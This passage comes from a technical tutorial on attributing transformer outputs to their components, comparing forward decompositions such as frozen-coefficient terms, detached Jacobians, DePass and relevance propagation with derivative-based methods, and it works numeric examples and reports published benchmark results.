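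Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the difference between the forward term and the direct effect for every attention head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 text sequences of 512 tokens. The difference averaged 49% of the average size of the direct effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). They then removed the nonlinearity by replacing the standard deviation with a fixed average in one normalization layer at a time while fine-tuning the model until it recovered. In the resulting model the difference was 0.00%, while in a control model with the same amount of fine-tuning and its LayerNorm intact it was 58%. The error therefore comes entirely from freezing the scale. The 49% applies to the logit of the correct token, though, not to a logit difference. A single logit can include a large offset shared by all tokens, which enlarges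 $T_{\text{rest}}$ but cancels in a logit difference.

The error may matter less for comparisons between components. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) recomputed its neuron-level results as direct effects and found that they differed from the forward terms only in magnitude. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* treats the final rescaling as roughly the same for all heads at a given step, so it does not change their ranking. This should hold unless a single component makes up much of the residual stream, as (0, 6) did above.

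Direct logit attribution also credits a component only with what it writes directly to the final sum. A later head may read an early head's output and amplify or cancel it, and a later MLP may turn a vector that doesn't point toward the answer into one that does. *Logit-Contribution Scoring* lists both cases as errors of its direct score and considers them more serious than the rescaling for early heads. The direct terms still add up to the output, because the later head and MLP have their own terms. In the linear example from the previous section, with $a = 1$, $m = 2a$ and $y = a + m$, direct attribution gives $a$ a term of 1 and $m$ a term of 2. Finding how much of the 3 comes from $a$ requires splitting the term of $m$ among its inputs.

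### Freezing the coefficients of a nonlinear block

If a block is nonlinear, its output doesn't split by itself, but the frozen coefficients of the previous section also work for vectors. They form a matrix $A(x)$ with $f(x) = A(x)\,x$, which one holds at its observed value $A^* = A(x^*)$. If the observed input is a sum of vectors $c$, then

$$f(x^*) = A^* x^* = \sum_c A^* c$$

and each $A^* c$ is a forward term. Every nonlinear block in a transformer permits this.

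- For **GELU** the frozen coefficient is the gate value $\Phi(z)$, which gave terms of 2.93 and −0.98 in the earlier example of a neuron with inputs 3 and −1. Swish works in the same way with the logistic function as its gate.
- For a **SwiGLU** layer one can freeze the whole factor $\mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}z)$. What remains, $W_{\text{up}}z$, is linear.
- For **attention** the frozen coefficients are the weights $A_{ij}$, and the values $W_V z_j$ are linear in the input.
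- For **normalization** the coefficient is one divided by the scale, as in direct logit attribution.

Biases get their own terms. The frozen version of each block is linear, or affine if it has biases, so the terms still add up to the output when we chain frozen blocks together. We can therefore trace a logit back through all the layers to the input tokens, or stop at any layer on the way. But terms from different depths should not be added together. In the example above, $a$ has a term of 3 once we have traced $m$ back to it, so adding the 2 for $m$ would count the same part of the output twice.

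### The detached Jacobian

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, carried this out for entire language models. Let $x^* = (x_0^*,\dots,x_k^*)$ be the embedding vectors of a particular input, and let $\tilde f$ be the network with all its coefficients frozen at the values they take on $x^*$. Two facts give the result. At $x^*$ the frozen network has the same output as the original, and, if there are no biases, it is a linear function of its input. A linear function equals its Jacobian multiplied by its input, so

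$$f(x^*) = \tilde f(x^*) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} J_i^+ x_i^*, \qquad J_i^+ = \frac{\partial \tilde f}{\partial x_i}$$

Golden calls the matrices $J_i^+$ the *detached Jacobian*, after PyTorch's *detach* operation, which makes automatic differentiation treat a computed quantity as a constant (a stop-gradient). One can compute these matrices without building $\tilde f$ separately, by running the ordinary model with stop-gradients on the gates, attention weights and normalization scales, and then differentiating. This takes about ten seconds for Llama 3.2 3B with an eight-token input.

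On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the reconstructed output vector had a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, the later version of the paper, reports an error below $10^{-13}$ in 64-bit. The error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, so it comes from rounding. Golden obtained such reconstructions for models from six families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3.

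The ordinary Jacobian, with no stop-gradients, did not come close to reproducing the output. Normalization alone is enough to see why. Because rescaling a vector does not change its RMSNorm output, the ordinary Jacobian multiplied by that vector is zero. For the vector (1, 7) the detached Jacobian returns the correct output, (0.2, 1.4), and the ordinary one returns (0, 0). (This leaves out a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero.)

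Since the equation holds by construction, the small error confirms that the code is correct and that the models' blocks have the required form. It isn't evidence that the terms describe how the model computes its prediction, because any other set of terms that adds up to the output would reconstruct it just as well.

### DePass

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits the vector at each token position into components, for example one for each input token, and carries them forward layer by layer. Normalization multiplies each component by the observed scale factor, and attention mixes the components using the observed weights. After the last layer, the dot product of each component with the predicted token's unembedding vector gives that component's contribution to the token's logit. For the prompt "The artist lives in Berlin, the capital of" and the prediction "Germany", the largest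 contributions come from "capital" (5.27) and "Berlin" (3.48).

The method departs from the frozen gate in the MLPs. DePass keeps each neuron's activation at its observed value and divides it among the components by a softmax. If component $c$ supplies $a_c$ to the input of a neuron with activation $h$, its share is

$$h\cdot\frac{e^{a_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{a_{c'}}}$$

In the GELU neuron with inputs 3 and −1, the activation is 1.95. The softmax shares are 1.92 and 0.04, whereas the frozen gate gave 2.93 and −0.98. Both pairs have the same sum, but the second component, which lowers the neuron's input, gets a positive share from the softmax and a negative one from the frozen gate. A softmax share always has the same sign as the activation. It is also never zero, so a third component that supplied nothing to this neuron would still receive 0.09. Hong and colleagues compare the softmax with other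 normalizations, so they treat it as a choice rather than something determined by the model.

### Relevance propagation rules

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is older than transformers. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it for image classifiers. They call the shares that it passes backwards "relevance" and require the relevance in every layer to add up to the same total. In the basic rule, neuron $k$ hands its relevance $R_k$ to its inputs in proportion to what each supplied:

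$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

For the neuron with inputs 3 and −1, the fractions are 3/2 and −1/2. If the neuron's relevance is 1.95, the inputs receive 2.93 and −0.98, the same as with a frozen gate.

Transformers need further rules for products, softmax and normalization. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) collects a standard set. In the formulas below, square brackets mark what the backward pass treats as a constant.

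| Block | Rule | Formula | Where the relevance goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU or Swish | identity rule | $z\,[\Phi(z)]$, or the logistic gate | the neuron's input |
| Attention | frozen attention | $\sum_j [A_{ij}]\,v_j$ | the values |
| Normalization | frozen scale | $(x-\mu(x))\,/\,[\sigma(x)]$ | the entries of $x$ |
| Gate times value | half rule | $\tfrac12\,pq+\tfrac12\,[pq]$ | half to each factor |

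Each formula changes its block's gradient but not its output, so multiplying gradient by activation in the modified network gives the relevance scores. Arras and colleagues prove this equivalence for LRP and a variant, AttnLRP. Computing AttnLRP this way was about 1.5 to 2 times faster than using the specialised software. Attribution graphs use the same technique to compute edges between learned features.

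The rules exist because plain gradients violate conservation. The half rule corrects the double counting of products, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues call "spurious doubling". The scaling in normalization can instead make the relevance collapse, for the same reason that the ordinary Jacobian was (0, 0) above.

Researchers disagree about which parts to freeze. AttnLRP does not freeze attention weights. It gives half the relevance of each weight-value product to the weight and passes that half through the softmax to the queries and keys. In a gated MLP, AttnLRP's half split also credits the gate, whereas Golden's stop-gradient on the Swish factor does not. The older method ALTI-Logit freezes the attention weights but keeps each MLP's output as a term instead of tracing it to the MLP's inputs.

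These choices determine whether some components can appear in the result. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work by changing where the name mover heads attend. A decomposition that freezes attention weights gives the S-inhibition heads no credit for this effect, however important it is. Likewise, if a gate is frozen, a component that acts only by opening that gate gets no credit.

### Many lists have the right sum

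A product is the simplest function that shows the problem. The output of $f(a,b) = ab$ at $(2,3)$ is 6, and any coefficients $(p,q)$ with $2p + 3q = 6$ reconstruct it.

| Coefficients $(p,q)$ | Term for $a$ | Term for $b$ | Sum | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 6 | 0 | 6 | freeze $b$ |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 6 | 6 | freeze $a$ |
| (1.5, 1) | 3 | 3 | 6 | half rule |
| (6, −2) | 12 | −6 | 6 | no usual rule |
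| (3, 2) | 6 | 6 | 12 | ordinary gradient |

The first four rows are exact forward decompositions, but the gradient terms in the last row do not sum to the output. If $a$ is an attention weight and $b$ a value, the second row is the frozen-attention rule and the third is the rule in AttnLRP.

In higher dimensions the freedom is enormous. If $A x = f(x)$ for some matrix $A$, then $A + B$ reconstructs the output as well for every matrix $B$ with $Bx = 0$. For a single token in Llama 3.2 3B, whose vectors have 3,072 entries, such matrices $B$ form a space of 3,072 × 3,071, or about 9.4 million, dimensions. One solution is available for any function whatsoever, provided $x \neq 0$:

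$$A = \frac{f(x)\,x^{\top}}{x\cdot x}$$

This decomposition reconstructs the output perfectly, but it can be written from the input and output alone and contains nothing about what happens between them.

This matrix also shows why other solutions need cautious interpretation. Golden found that detached Jacobians are close to low rank, meaning that a few pairs of input and output directions account for most of the map. For the Marin prompt, the leading input directions correspond to words of the prompt, such as "bridge", and the leading output directions to possible next words, such as "most". But the empty matrix above has rank one, with the input and the output as its only pair of directions. Finding the prompt in the input directions and the prediction in the output directions is therefore weak evidence about mechanism. Golden's results also include secondary directions and separate matrices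 for each layer, and their interest depends on this additional content.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, make the freedom explicit. Their method sends the unembedding vector of the predicted token backwards through the network. At each SwiGLU neuron they give a weight $\mu_{\text{up}}$ to the linear path and $\mu_{\text{gate}}$ to the gate's path, with

$$\mu_{\text{up}}+\mu_{\text{gate}} = 1$$

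and at each head they split the credit among query, key and value with three weights that also sum to one. Setting $\mu_{\text{up}}=1$ gives all the credit to the path that Golden leaves linear, and equal weights give the half rule.

### Grounds for choosing one split

The original justification for LRP was conservation, meaning that the terms sum to the output. Bach and colleagues wrote that a decomposition that satisfies conservation is neither unique nor necessarily meaningful. In their counterexample, each input receives a share of a classifier's output in proportion to the absolute size of its contribution. The shares sum to the output, but they all have the same sign as the output, even for inputs whose contributions had the opposite sign. Bach and colleagues considered this unrealistic for many classification problems. The softmax shares in DePass also all have the same sign within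 a single neuron, although a component's total can still be negative because some neurons lower the logit.

Bach and colleagues suggest further constraints, such as an ordering condition. When a neuron's relevance and total input are both positive, an input that contributed more should receive at least as much relevance. Both the frozen gate and the softmax satisfy this for the neuron with inputs 3 and −1, so the condition gives no reason to prefer either. Requiring conservation also assumes that the output can be divided without remainder. Some methods drop this requirement. AttnLRP and Layer-wise Target Propagation, for example, do not conserve relevance through a softmax, because a softmax has nonzero outputs even when all its inputs are zero.

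The architecture gives a more specific reason to freeze some factors. Attention weights determine where a head takes information from, and values determine what information it takes. Jantsch and colleagues distinguish "control" from "content" pathways, and freezing the control while tracing the content is natural if one wants to know where the content came from. This assumes that each factor in a formula has only one of these roles, which is false for the bilinear layer that Shazeer tested, $(Wz)\odot(Vz)$. Swapping $W$ and $V$ does not change the function, but if one always freezes the first factor, the swap moves all the credit from $V$ to $W$. Only an even split of the credit is unaffected. In SwiGLU, only one of the two factors passes through Swish, but this difference does not show that the gate carries no content.

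**Agreement with interventions** is evidence from outside the decomposition. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues defend their rules by arguing that the scores match activation patching better than ordinary gradients do. But in the product example, removing either factor changes the output by 6, while forward terms must sum to 6, so no forward decomposition can match both effects.

Most tests of this kind avoid the conflict by comparing rankings. They remove the highest-scoring tokens and measure how far the probability of the right answer falls, or keep only those tokens and measure how much of the probability remains. Which method does better can depend on how the tokens are removed. Hong and colleagues deleted tokens from the prompts of Llama-2-13b-chat, and on the Known 1000 set of factual questions, removing DePass's top tokens did more damage than removing the top tokens from attention-based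 scores. Jantsch and colleagues instead replaced the tokens' embeddings with zeros in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and on the same questions averaged attention weights did better than DePass.

| Score (surviving minus remaining probability, higher is better) | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2.0 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Average attention weight | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
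| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

These results come from Jantsch and colleagues. SQuAD contains questions about paragraphs, and IMDb contains film reviews. Two methods that both trace a logit through a largely frozen network score very differently, and on IMDb one of them does worse than chance. A method can also score well without decomposing the logit. Averaged attention weights do not add up to any logit, yet on SQuAD they nearly match the best method. A high score therefore supports a method's ranking of tokens under one type of removal, but not the sizes of its terms.

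DePass has also had some practical success. When Hong and colleagues added false statements to prompts, the accuracy of Llama-2-7b-chat on a set of factual completions fell from 57.5% to 10.2%. Masking the tokens that DePass traced to an "untruthful" direction in the model's vectors raised accuracy to 43.1%, while an earlier masking method raised it to 25.7%. On the multiple-choice test TruthfulQA, however, the earlier method did better for both Qwen2 models.

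Human annotation is another external standard. Arras and colleagues took about 29,000 sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject, and measured how highly each method ranks the subject among the input tokens. A method's score is the average of 1/rank, so a score of 1 means it always ranks the subject first.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.81 | 0.62 |
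| LRP (attention frozen) | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| AttnLRP (attention not frozen) | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Random scores | 0.36 | 0.33 |

All three decompositions clearly beat gradient times activation, which is no better than chance on GPT-2 small. But the best method for GPT-2 is not the best for Llama, and Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal. The test assumes a model that picks the right verb form relies on the grammatical subject. This is plausible, since each sentence also has a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, but a method could score lower for correctly attributing the choice to something else.

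None of these reasons justifies using one split for every purpose. A published forward term is therefore incomplete unless the paper also states the rule that produced it, especially how that rule treats attention weights, gates and biases.

### What a forward term supports

Once the rule is stated, a forward term supports an exact claim about one output. If head X's contribution of 2 is its direct logit attribution, then the vector it wrote, divided by the normalization scale on that prompt, accounts for 2 of the 3.56. Forward terms are useful for finding where an answer enters the residual stream, or for noticing that two large terms cancel.

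The claim does not extend to other values of the component, because the frozen coefficients would change with it. In the normalization example, a component with a term of +1.2 had a direct effect of −0.4. In the product, if we freeze $a$, its term is zero, but doubling $a$ doubles the output. If we freeze $b$ instead, we correctly predict the effect of any change in $a$, but we predict that changing $b$ has no effect. We need the function as well as the terms to tell which of these predictions to trust.

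Both versions of Golden's paper note that the detached Jacobian matrices reproduce the output only at the exact input that produced them, and that the matrices are very different a short distance away. The later version's term "pointwise linear" is therefore more accurate than the first version's "locally linear", which suggests that the detached Jacobian remains valid for nearby inputs. A ReLU network is locally linear in the ordinary sense because its Jacobian stays the same until some neuron switches on or off, whereas a transformer's gates, attention weights and scales change continuously.

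In a pilot experiment on steering, Golden applied one detached Jacobian to other inputs. The matrix came from a middle layer on the phrase "The Golden Gate". Golden multiplied the embeddings of a new prompt, "Here is a painting of the", by this matrix and mixed the result into the same layer's output. Qwen 3 8B then continued the prompt with the Golden Gate Bridge. The experiment shows that the matrix maps even unrelated embeddings to vectors that make the model write about the bridge. The evidence for this effect is the changed continuation after an intervention with a new vector, and the terms that add up to the output on the original phrase did not predict it.

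## Differential decomposition: how small changes propagate

Unlike the detached Jacobian, the ordinary Jacobian lets gates, attention weights and normalization scales change along with the input, so it describes how the real network responds to a small change. For a block that turns a vector $z$ into a vector $f(z)$, its entries are the partial derivatives

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j}, \qquad f(z+\delta) \approx f(z) + J\delta$$

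The approximation improves as the change $\delta$ gets smaller. It estimates only the difference between two outputs, so adding a constant to $f$ changes the output but not $J$.

### The Jacobian of each block

In an MLP, a small change $\delta$ in the input changes the neurons' inputs by $W_{\text{in}}\delta$. Each neuron multiplies its change by the slope of the activation function at its current input $s_k$, and $W_{\text{out}}$ turns the new activations into a new output. Therefore

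$$J_{\text{MLP}} = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(g'(s)\big)\,W_{\text{in}}$$

where $\mathrm{diag}$ places the slopes on the diagonal of a matrix with zeros elsewhere. With frozen gates, the ratio $g(s_k)/s_k$ replaces the slope, and for GELU the two can even have opposite signs. At $s=-1$ the ratio is 0.159 but the slope is −0.083, because GELU dips below zero and is still falling at that point. Raising the neuron's input from −1 to −0.9 lowers its output from −0.159 to −0.166.

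A SwiGLU layer multiplies two factors that both depend on $z$, so the product rule gives two terms. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, write its Jacobian as

$$J = W_{\text{out}}\Big[\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}z)\big)W_{\text{up}} + \mathrm{diag}\big(W_{\text{up}}z\odot \mathrm{Swish}'(W_{\text{gate}}z)\big)W_{\text{gate}}\Big]$$

Freezing the Swish factor keeps the $W_{\text{up}}$ term and drops the $W_{\text{gate}}$ term, which describes how the gate itself responds.

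For the softmax it is easiest to start from the logarithm, $\log p_i = s_i - \log\sum_k e^{s_k}$. Its derivative with respect to $s_j$ is $1-p_j$ if $i=j$ and $-p_j$ otherwise. Multiplying by $p_i$ gives

$$J_{\text{softmax}} = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$$

With two positions and equal weights, the entries of the softmax Jacobian are 0.25 and −0.25. To first order, raising one score by 1 therefore adds 0.25 to its weight, but the actual increase is 0.231. Every row sums to zero because adding the same number to all the scores leaves the weights unchanged.

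An attention head multiplies weights by values, so its response also has two parts:

$$\delta a_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,\delta z_j + \sum_j \delta A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,z_j$$

Jaca and colleagues call the sum with $\delta z_j$ "mixing" and the sum with $\delta A_{ij}$ "routing". Freezing attention removes the routing part. This would change nothing if heads put all their weight on one position, since the softmax Jacobian is zero there. To check this, they measured the entropy of the attention weights in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They expressed it as a fraction of its maximum, where 0 means all the weight is on one position and 1 means the weights are equal. The fraction was between 0.4 and 0.8 across heads and layers, so the routing part remains active.

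For RMSNorm with $\gamma=1$ and no small constant in the denominator, the output is $x/r$, where $r$ is the root mean square of the $d$ entries of $x$, and $\partial r/\partial x_j = x_j/(dr)$. The quotient rule then gives

$$J_{\text{RMS}} = \frac{1}{r}\left(I - \frac{xx^{\top}}{d\,r^2}\right)$$

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proves the version that includes both constants. The matrix in brackets is a projection that removes the part of a change parallel to $x$, because normalization undoes any change in length. The rest is scaled by $1/r$. Doubling $x$ therefore halves the Jacobian without changing the output, and a token with a large residual stream passes smaller gradients back to earlier layers.

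The projection deletes one of the 768 directions in GPT-2 small's residual stream, so a random change loses on average only 1/768 of its squared length. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) compared untrained networks that used ordinary RMSNorm with copies in which a stop-gradient on the scale removed the projection. The effective rank of the network's Jacobian, a measure of how many directions it transmits at comparable strength, differed by at most 0.4% of the full rank. But the deleted direction is that of $x$, and gradient times activation, summed over all entries, multiplies the Jacobian by $x$.

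### RMSNorm at (3, 4)

At $x=(3,4)$ the root mean square is $\sqrt{12.5}=3.54$ and the output is (0.85, 1.13). The Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.181 & -0.136 \\ -0.136 & 0.102\end{pmatrix}$$

The scores for the second output coordinate, 1.13, are as follows.

| Quantity | First input (3) | Second input (4) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward terms, scale frozen | 0 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Gradient times activation | −0.41 | 0.41 | 0 |
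| Intervention effects, baseline zero | −0.28 | 1.13 | 0.85 |

The second output coordinate is $4/3.54$. The first input, 3, affects this value only through the scale, 3.54. The forward decomposition holds the scale constant, so the first input's forward term is 0.

The first input's differential value is $3\times(-0.136)=-0.41$. Increasing the first input increases the scale, which shrinks the second coordinate. If the first input grows by 1%, from 3 to 3.03, the second coordinate falls from 1.1314 to 1.1273, a change of −0.0041, as the derivative predicts.

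Replacing the 3 with 0 lowers the root mean square to 2.83 and raises the second coordinate from 1.13 to 1.41, so the ablation effect is $1.13-1.41=-0.28$. This has the same sign as the derivative times the input, $3\times(-0.136)=-0.41$, but is only about two thirds as large. The difference arises because the slope is close to its steepest at 3 and flattens to zero as the first input approaches zero. The average slope over that range is −0.094, which multiplied by 3 gives the ablation effect of −0.28.

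For the second input, the forward term and the ablation effect are both 1.13, because removing the 4 sets the coordinate to zero. The differential value is only 0.41, because raising the 4 also raises the scale, which cancels 64% of the gain.

### From blocks to paths

Block $\ell$ turns the residual stream $h_{\ell-1}$ into $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$, so its contribution to the derivative is $I + J_\ell$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J_\ell$ includes the block's normalization. The chain rule multiplies these factors. For two blocks,

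$$\frac{\partial h_2}{\partial h_0} = (I+J_2)(I+J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2J_1$$

Each summand corresponds to a path that a small change can take: past both blocks, through either one alone, or through both. With $L$ blocks there are $2^L$ paths. GPT-2 small has 24 blocks, counting attention and MLP separately, so it has about 16.8 million paths, or about $10^{17}$ if each head counts as its own route.

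To avoid listing every path, Everett groups the paths by the number of blocks they pass through and computes each group's sum with a recurrence that needs on the order of $L^2$ matrix multiplications. In untrained networks of 48 MLP blocks without attention, the group of paths through exactly three blocks had the largest sum, so most of the sensitivity came from short paths. The groups' sizes do not add up to the size of the whole Jacobian, because paths can reinforce or cancel one another. In GPT-2 small, the MLP Jacobians of different layers are uncorrelated before training. After training, their average correlation is 0.18, and their sum is 1.78 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated.

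A path expansion resembles a list of contributions, and it is easy to read it as one. A network with a single number in its residual stream and two blocks that each square their input shows the difference. Starting from $h_0=1$,

$$h_1 = 1+1^2 = 2, \qquad h_2 = 2+2^2 = 6$$

A block's slope at input $h$ is $2h$, which is 2 for the first block and 4 for the second. If we freeze one factor of each square, the coefficient is $h$ instead, which is 1 for the first block and 2 for the second.

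| Path | Derivative | Frozen coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Past both blocks | 1 | 1 |
| Through block 1 only | 2 | 1 |
| Through block 2 only | 4 | 2 |
| Through both | 8 | 2 |
| Sum | 15 | 6 |

Since $h_0$ is 1, each entry is also its path's score after multiplication by the input. The frozen coefficients add up to the output, 6. The derivatives add up to 15, the network's sensitivity to $h_0$. For example, raising $h_0$ to 1.01 raises the output by 0.151. The path through both blocks makes up 53% of the sensitivity but 33% of the output.

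The entry of 4 for block 2 depends on $h_1=2$, which includes block 1's contribution. Without block 1, the slope of block 2 would be 2. A path's derivative is therefore calculated with the whole network running, and it does not give the effect of cutting the other paths.

### Euler's theorem

How far the sum of gradient times input misses the output is predictable for a large class of functions. A function is *homogeneous of degree $k$* if multiplying its input by any positive number $t$ multiplies its output by $t^k$. The earlier derivation for bias-free ReLU networks, which have degree 1, extends to any degree $k$ and gives Euler's theorem:

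$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = k\,f(x)$$

ReLU has no derivative at zero, but *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that the theorem still covers ReLU networks.

| Function | Degree $k$ | Gradient times input adds up to |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map, bias-free ReLU network | 1 | the output |
| Product $ab$, bilinear MLP layer | 2 | twice the output |
| Three bilinear layers in a row | 8 | eight times the output |
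| RMSNorm | 0 | zero |

Degrees multiply when functions are composed, so three layers of degree 2 give a function of degree 8. Sarpong and Commey say that gradient times input sums to the output only for linear functions, but this is too narrow because it also holds for any bias-free ReLU network.

For a homogeneous function of degree $k$, the slope at $\alpha x$ is $\alpha^{k-1}$ times the slope at $x$. The average of $\alpha^{k-1}$ between 0 and 1 is $1/k$, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline equal gradient times input divided by $k$. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) removes the biases from the network and then uses this result to replace an average over many gradients with a single gradient. For a product of two inputs, dividing by 2 gives the half rule in relevance propagation.

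GELU is only approximately homogeneous. At input $s$, its slope times $s$ exceeds its output by $s^2\varphi(s)$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. This excess is at most about 0.29, and the corresponding maximum for Swish is about 0.44. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) calls a function approximately homogeneous when such an excess is bounded. For a strongly active neuron, the error is negligible relative to the output. The large discrepancies in a transformer come from products and normalization.

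The normalization before the unembedding has a drastic consequence. Doubling the final residual stream of GPT-2 small leaves the logit difference unchanged. If we take the gradient at that point without freezing the scale and score each of the 157 vectors in the final sum, the scores add up to zero, whether the logit difference is 3.56 or 0.1. The small constant $\epsilon$ in the denominator hardly helps. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show that passing gradient times input back through LayerNorm multiplies the total by

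$$\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

With $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ and a variance of 1, a hundred-thousandth of the total is left.

Attention heads cause a different error. Ali and colleagues derive that a head adds twice the covariance between its attention scores and its values, weighted by the gradient of the output. The factor of 2 follows from Euler's theorem, because each score is a product of two vectors and so has degree 2. The covariance can have either sign, so a head can increase or reduce the total.

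Ali and colleagues then compared the sum of the input scores with the output in trained models. On a transformer that classifies handwritten digits, the two were almost anticorrelated. Freezing the attention weights and normalization scales brought the sums close to the outputs, with small deviations that probably come from biases. Yet plain gradients ranked the inputs almost as well as frozen ones on this task. To test the rankings, they restored parts of the image in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the right class rose. Plain gradients scored 0.942, frozen ones 0.948 and a random order 0.324. On film reviews the difference was larger, 0.847 against 0.908, and freezing the normalization alone produced nearly all of the gain. Scores that don't sum to the output therefore can't be read as shares of it, but a user who only needs the ranking may lose very little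 by using them.

### Saturation

A component can be essential to an output and still have a derivative near zero when the function has levelled off at the observed point, as $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$ did at (1, 1). Softmax attention also levels off at high inputs, whereas the slope of GELU and Swish neurons there is close to 1.

Suppose a head splits its attention weight between two positions with scores $s$ and 0. The weight on the first position is $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and its derivative with respect to $s$ is $p(1-p)$.

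| Score $s$ | Weight | Drop in weight if $s$ is set to 0 | Gradient times score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.231 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.381 | 0.210 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.482 | 0.071 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.4997 | 0.0027 |

As the score grows, the effect of removing it also grows, while its differential value (gradient times score) rises slightly and then falls toward zero. At a score of 8, a component that supplies the whole score determines where the head attends, but its differential value is about 0.5% of its removal effect. Freezing the attention weights doesn't correct this underestimate, because the score then has no forward term.

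*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, rules out such results with an axiom called sensitivity. If only one input differs from the baseline and the output changes, that input must receive a nonzero score. Gradient times input violates this axiom for $\min(1,x)$ at $x=2$. The slope there is 0, so the score is 0, even though setting $x$ to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0.

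By the chain rule, sensitivity through a neuron is the product of how strongly the input moves the neuron and how strongly the neuron moves the output, so either factor can make it low. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) computes the two factors separately for every neuron in some very small networks. Saturation reduced how far the input could move the neurons and changed which ones ranked as most important. A derivative-based ranking from one input may therefore fail on another input that pushes the same neurons into a flat region of their activation function, even with the same weights and wiring.

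### Noisy gradients

Derivatives can also be large for reasons that hardly matter to the output. The function

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$$

never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between −9 and 11 over distances of about 0.003. Anyone who measures the slope at one point could conclude that $x$ lowers the output ninefold. The gradient is exact at that point, so "noise" is a loose word for it. The slope is simply a poor guide to any change larger than the ripples.

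Depth makes this more likely. In a ReLU network the slope jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off, and a switch in an early layer alters every path through that neuron. Changes in multiplied factors also compound. If 24 single-number factors each grow by 5%, their product becomes 3.2 times as large. Activation functions such as GELU replace the jumps with smooth transitions, which can still be steep.

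A common remedy is SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. Sarpong and Commey explain that if the noise is Gaussian, this average is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output is the original model's output averaged over the same noise. In the example above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 removes the ripples and leaves a slope of 1. The version that averages absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model. The method also doesn't determine how much noise to add. More noise gives steadier scores, but they describe the model's behaviour over a wider neighbourhood rather than at the original input.

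### What derivatives are good for

The derivative is the right tool for choosing a small change because, among all changes of a given small length, the one along the gradient raises the output most. The size of the gradient gives the increase per unit of length. Training uses the gradient at every step to adjust the weights to lower the loss.

The RMSNorm example shows why a forward decomposition cannot replace a differential one here. At (3, 4), the forward terms attribute the second output coordinate's whole value to the second input, which suggests raising that input. Raising the second input alone by 0.1 increases the coordinate by 0.0099. The gradient is (−0.136, 0.102), so the coordinate increases fastest when the first input is lowered as the second is raised. A step of the same length in that direction, to (2.92, 4.06), increases the coordinate by 0.0167.

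For a whole output vector, the largest singular value of the Jacobian is the greatest factor by which a small input change can grow. Jaca and colleagues found values above 1 for both the attention and the MLP block at every layer of the Qwen model. They also added small random perturbations of different sizes to a single token's vector. In the middle layers, the size of the resulting change grew as the 0.993 power of the size of the perturbation, where exact proportionality would give 1. Below a certain perturbation size, rounding errors in the 16-bit arithmetic swamped the response. These results support using the derivative to predict the effect of small random perturbations, but removing a head or replacing a feature is usually a much larger change in a particular direction.

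Derivatives also take little compute, because one backward pass gives the slope of a single output with respect to every component. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, use them to decide which experiments to run. They wanted to find heads that improve the translation of ambiguous words when forced to put 99% of their attention on a helpful word in the context. Testing every combination of head and word relation would take thousands of evaluations per model, so they took gradients with respect to the attention weights and ran the intervention only on the combinations with the highest values. This saved more than 96% of the computation.

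The quality of the selection depended heavily on which loss Maka and colleagues differentiated. They measured it by average precision, which is 1 if every helpful combination ranks above every unhelpful one. Across models and tasks, average precision was between 0.45 and 0.68 with a loss that compares the probabilities of the right and wrong words. It ranged from below 0.001 to 0.36 with the usual loss on the correct word alone. Even with the better loss, accuracy did not always rise with the gradient, and they kept the intervention as the final measurement.

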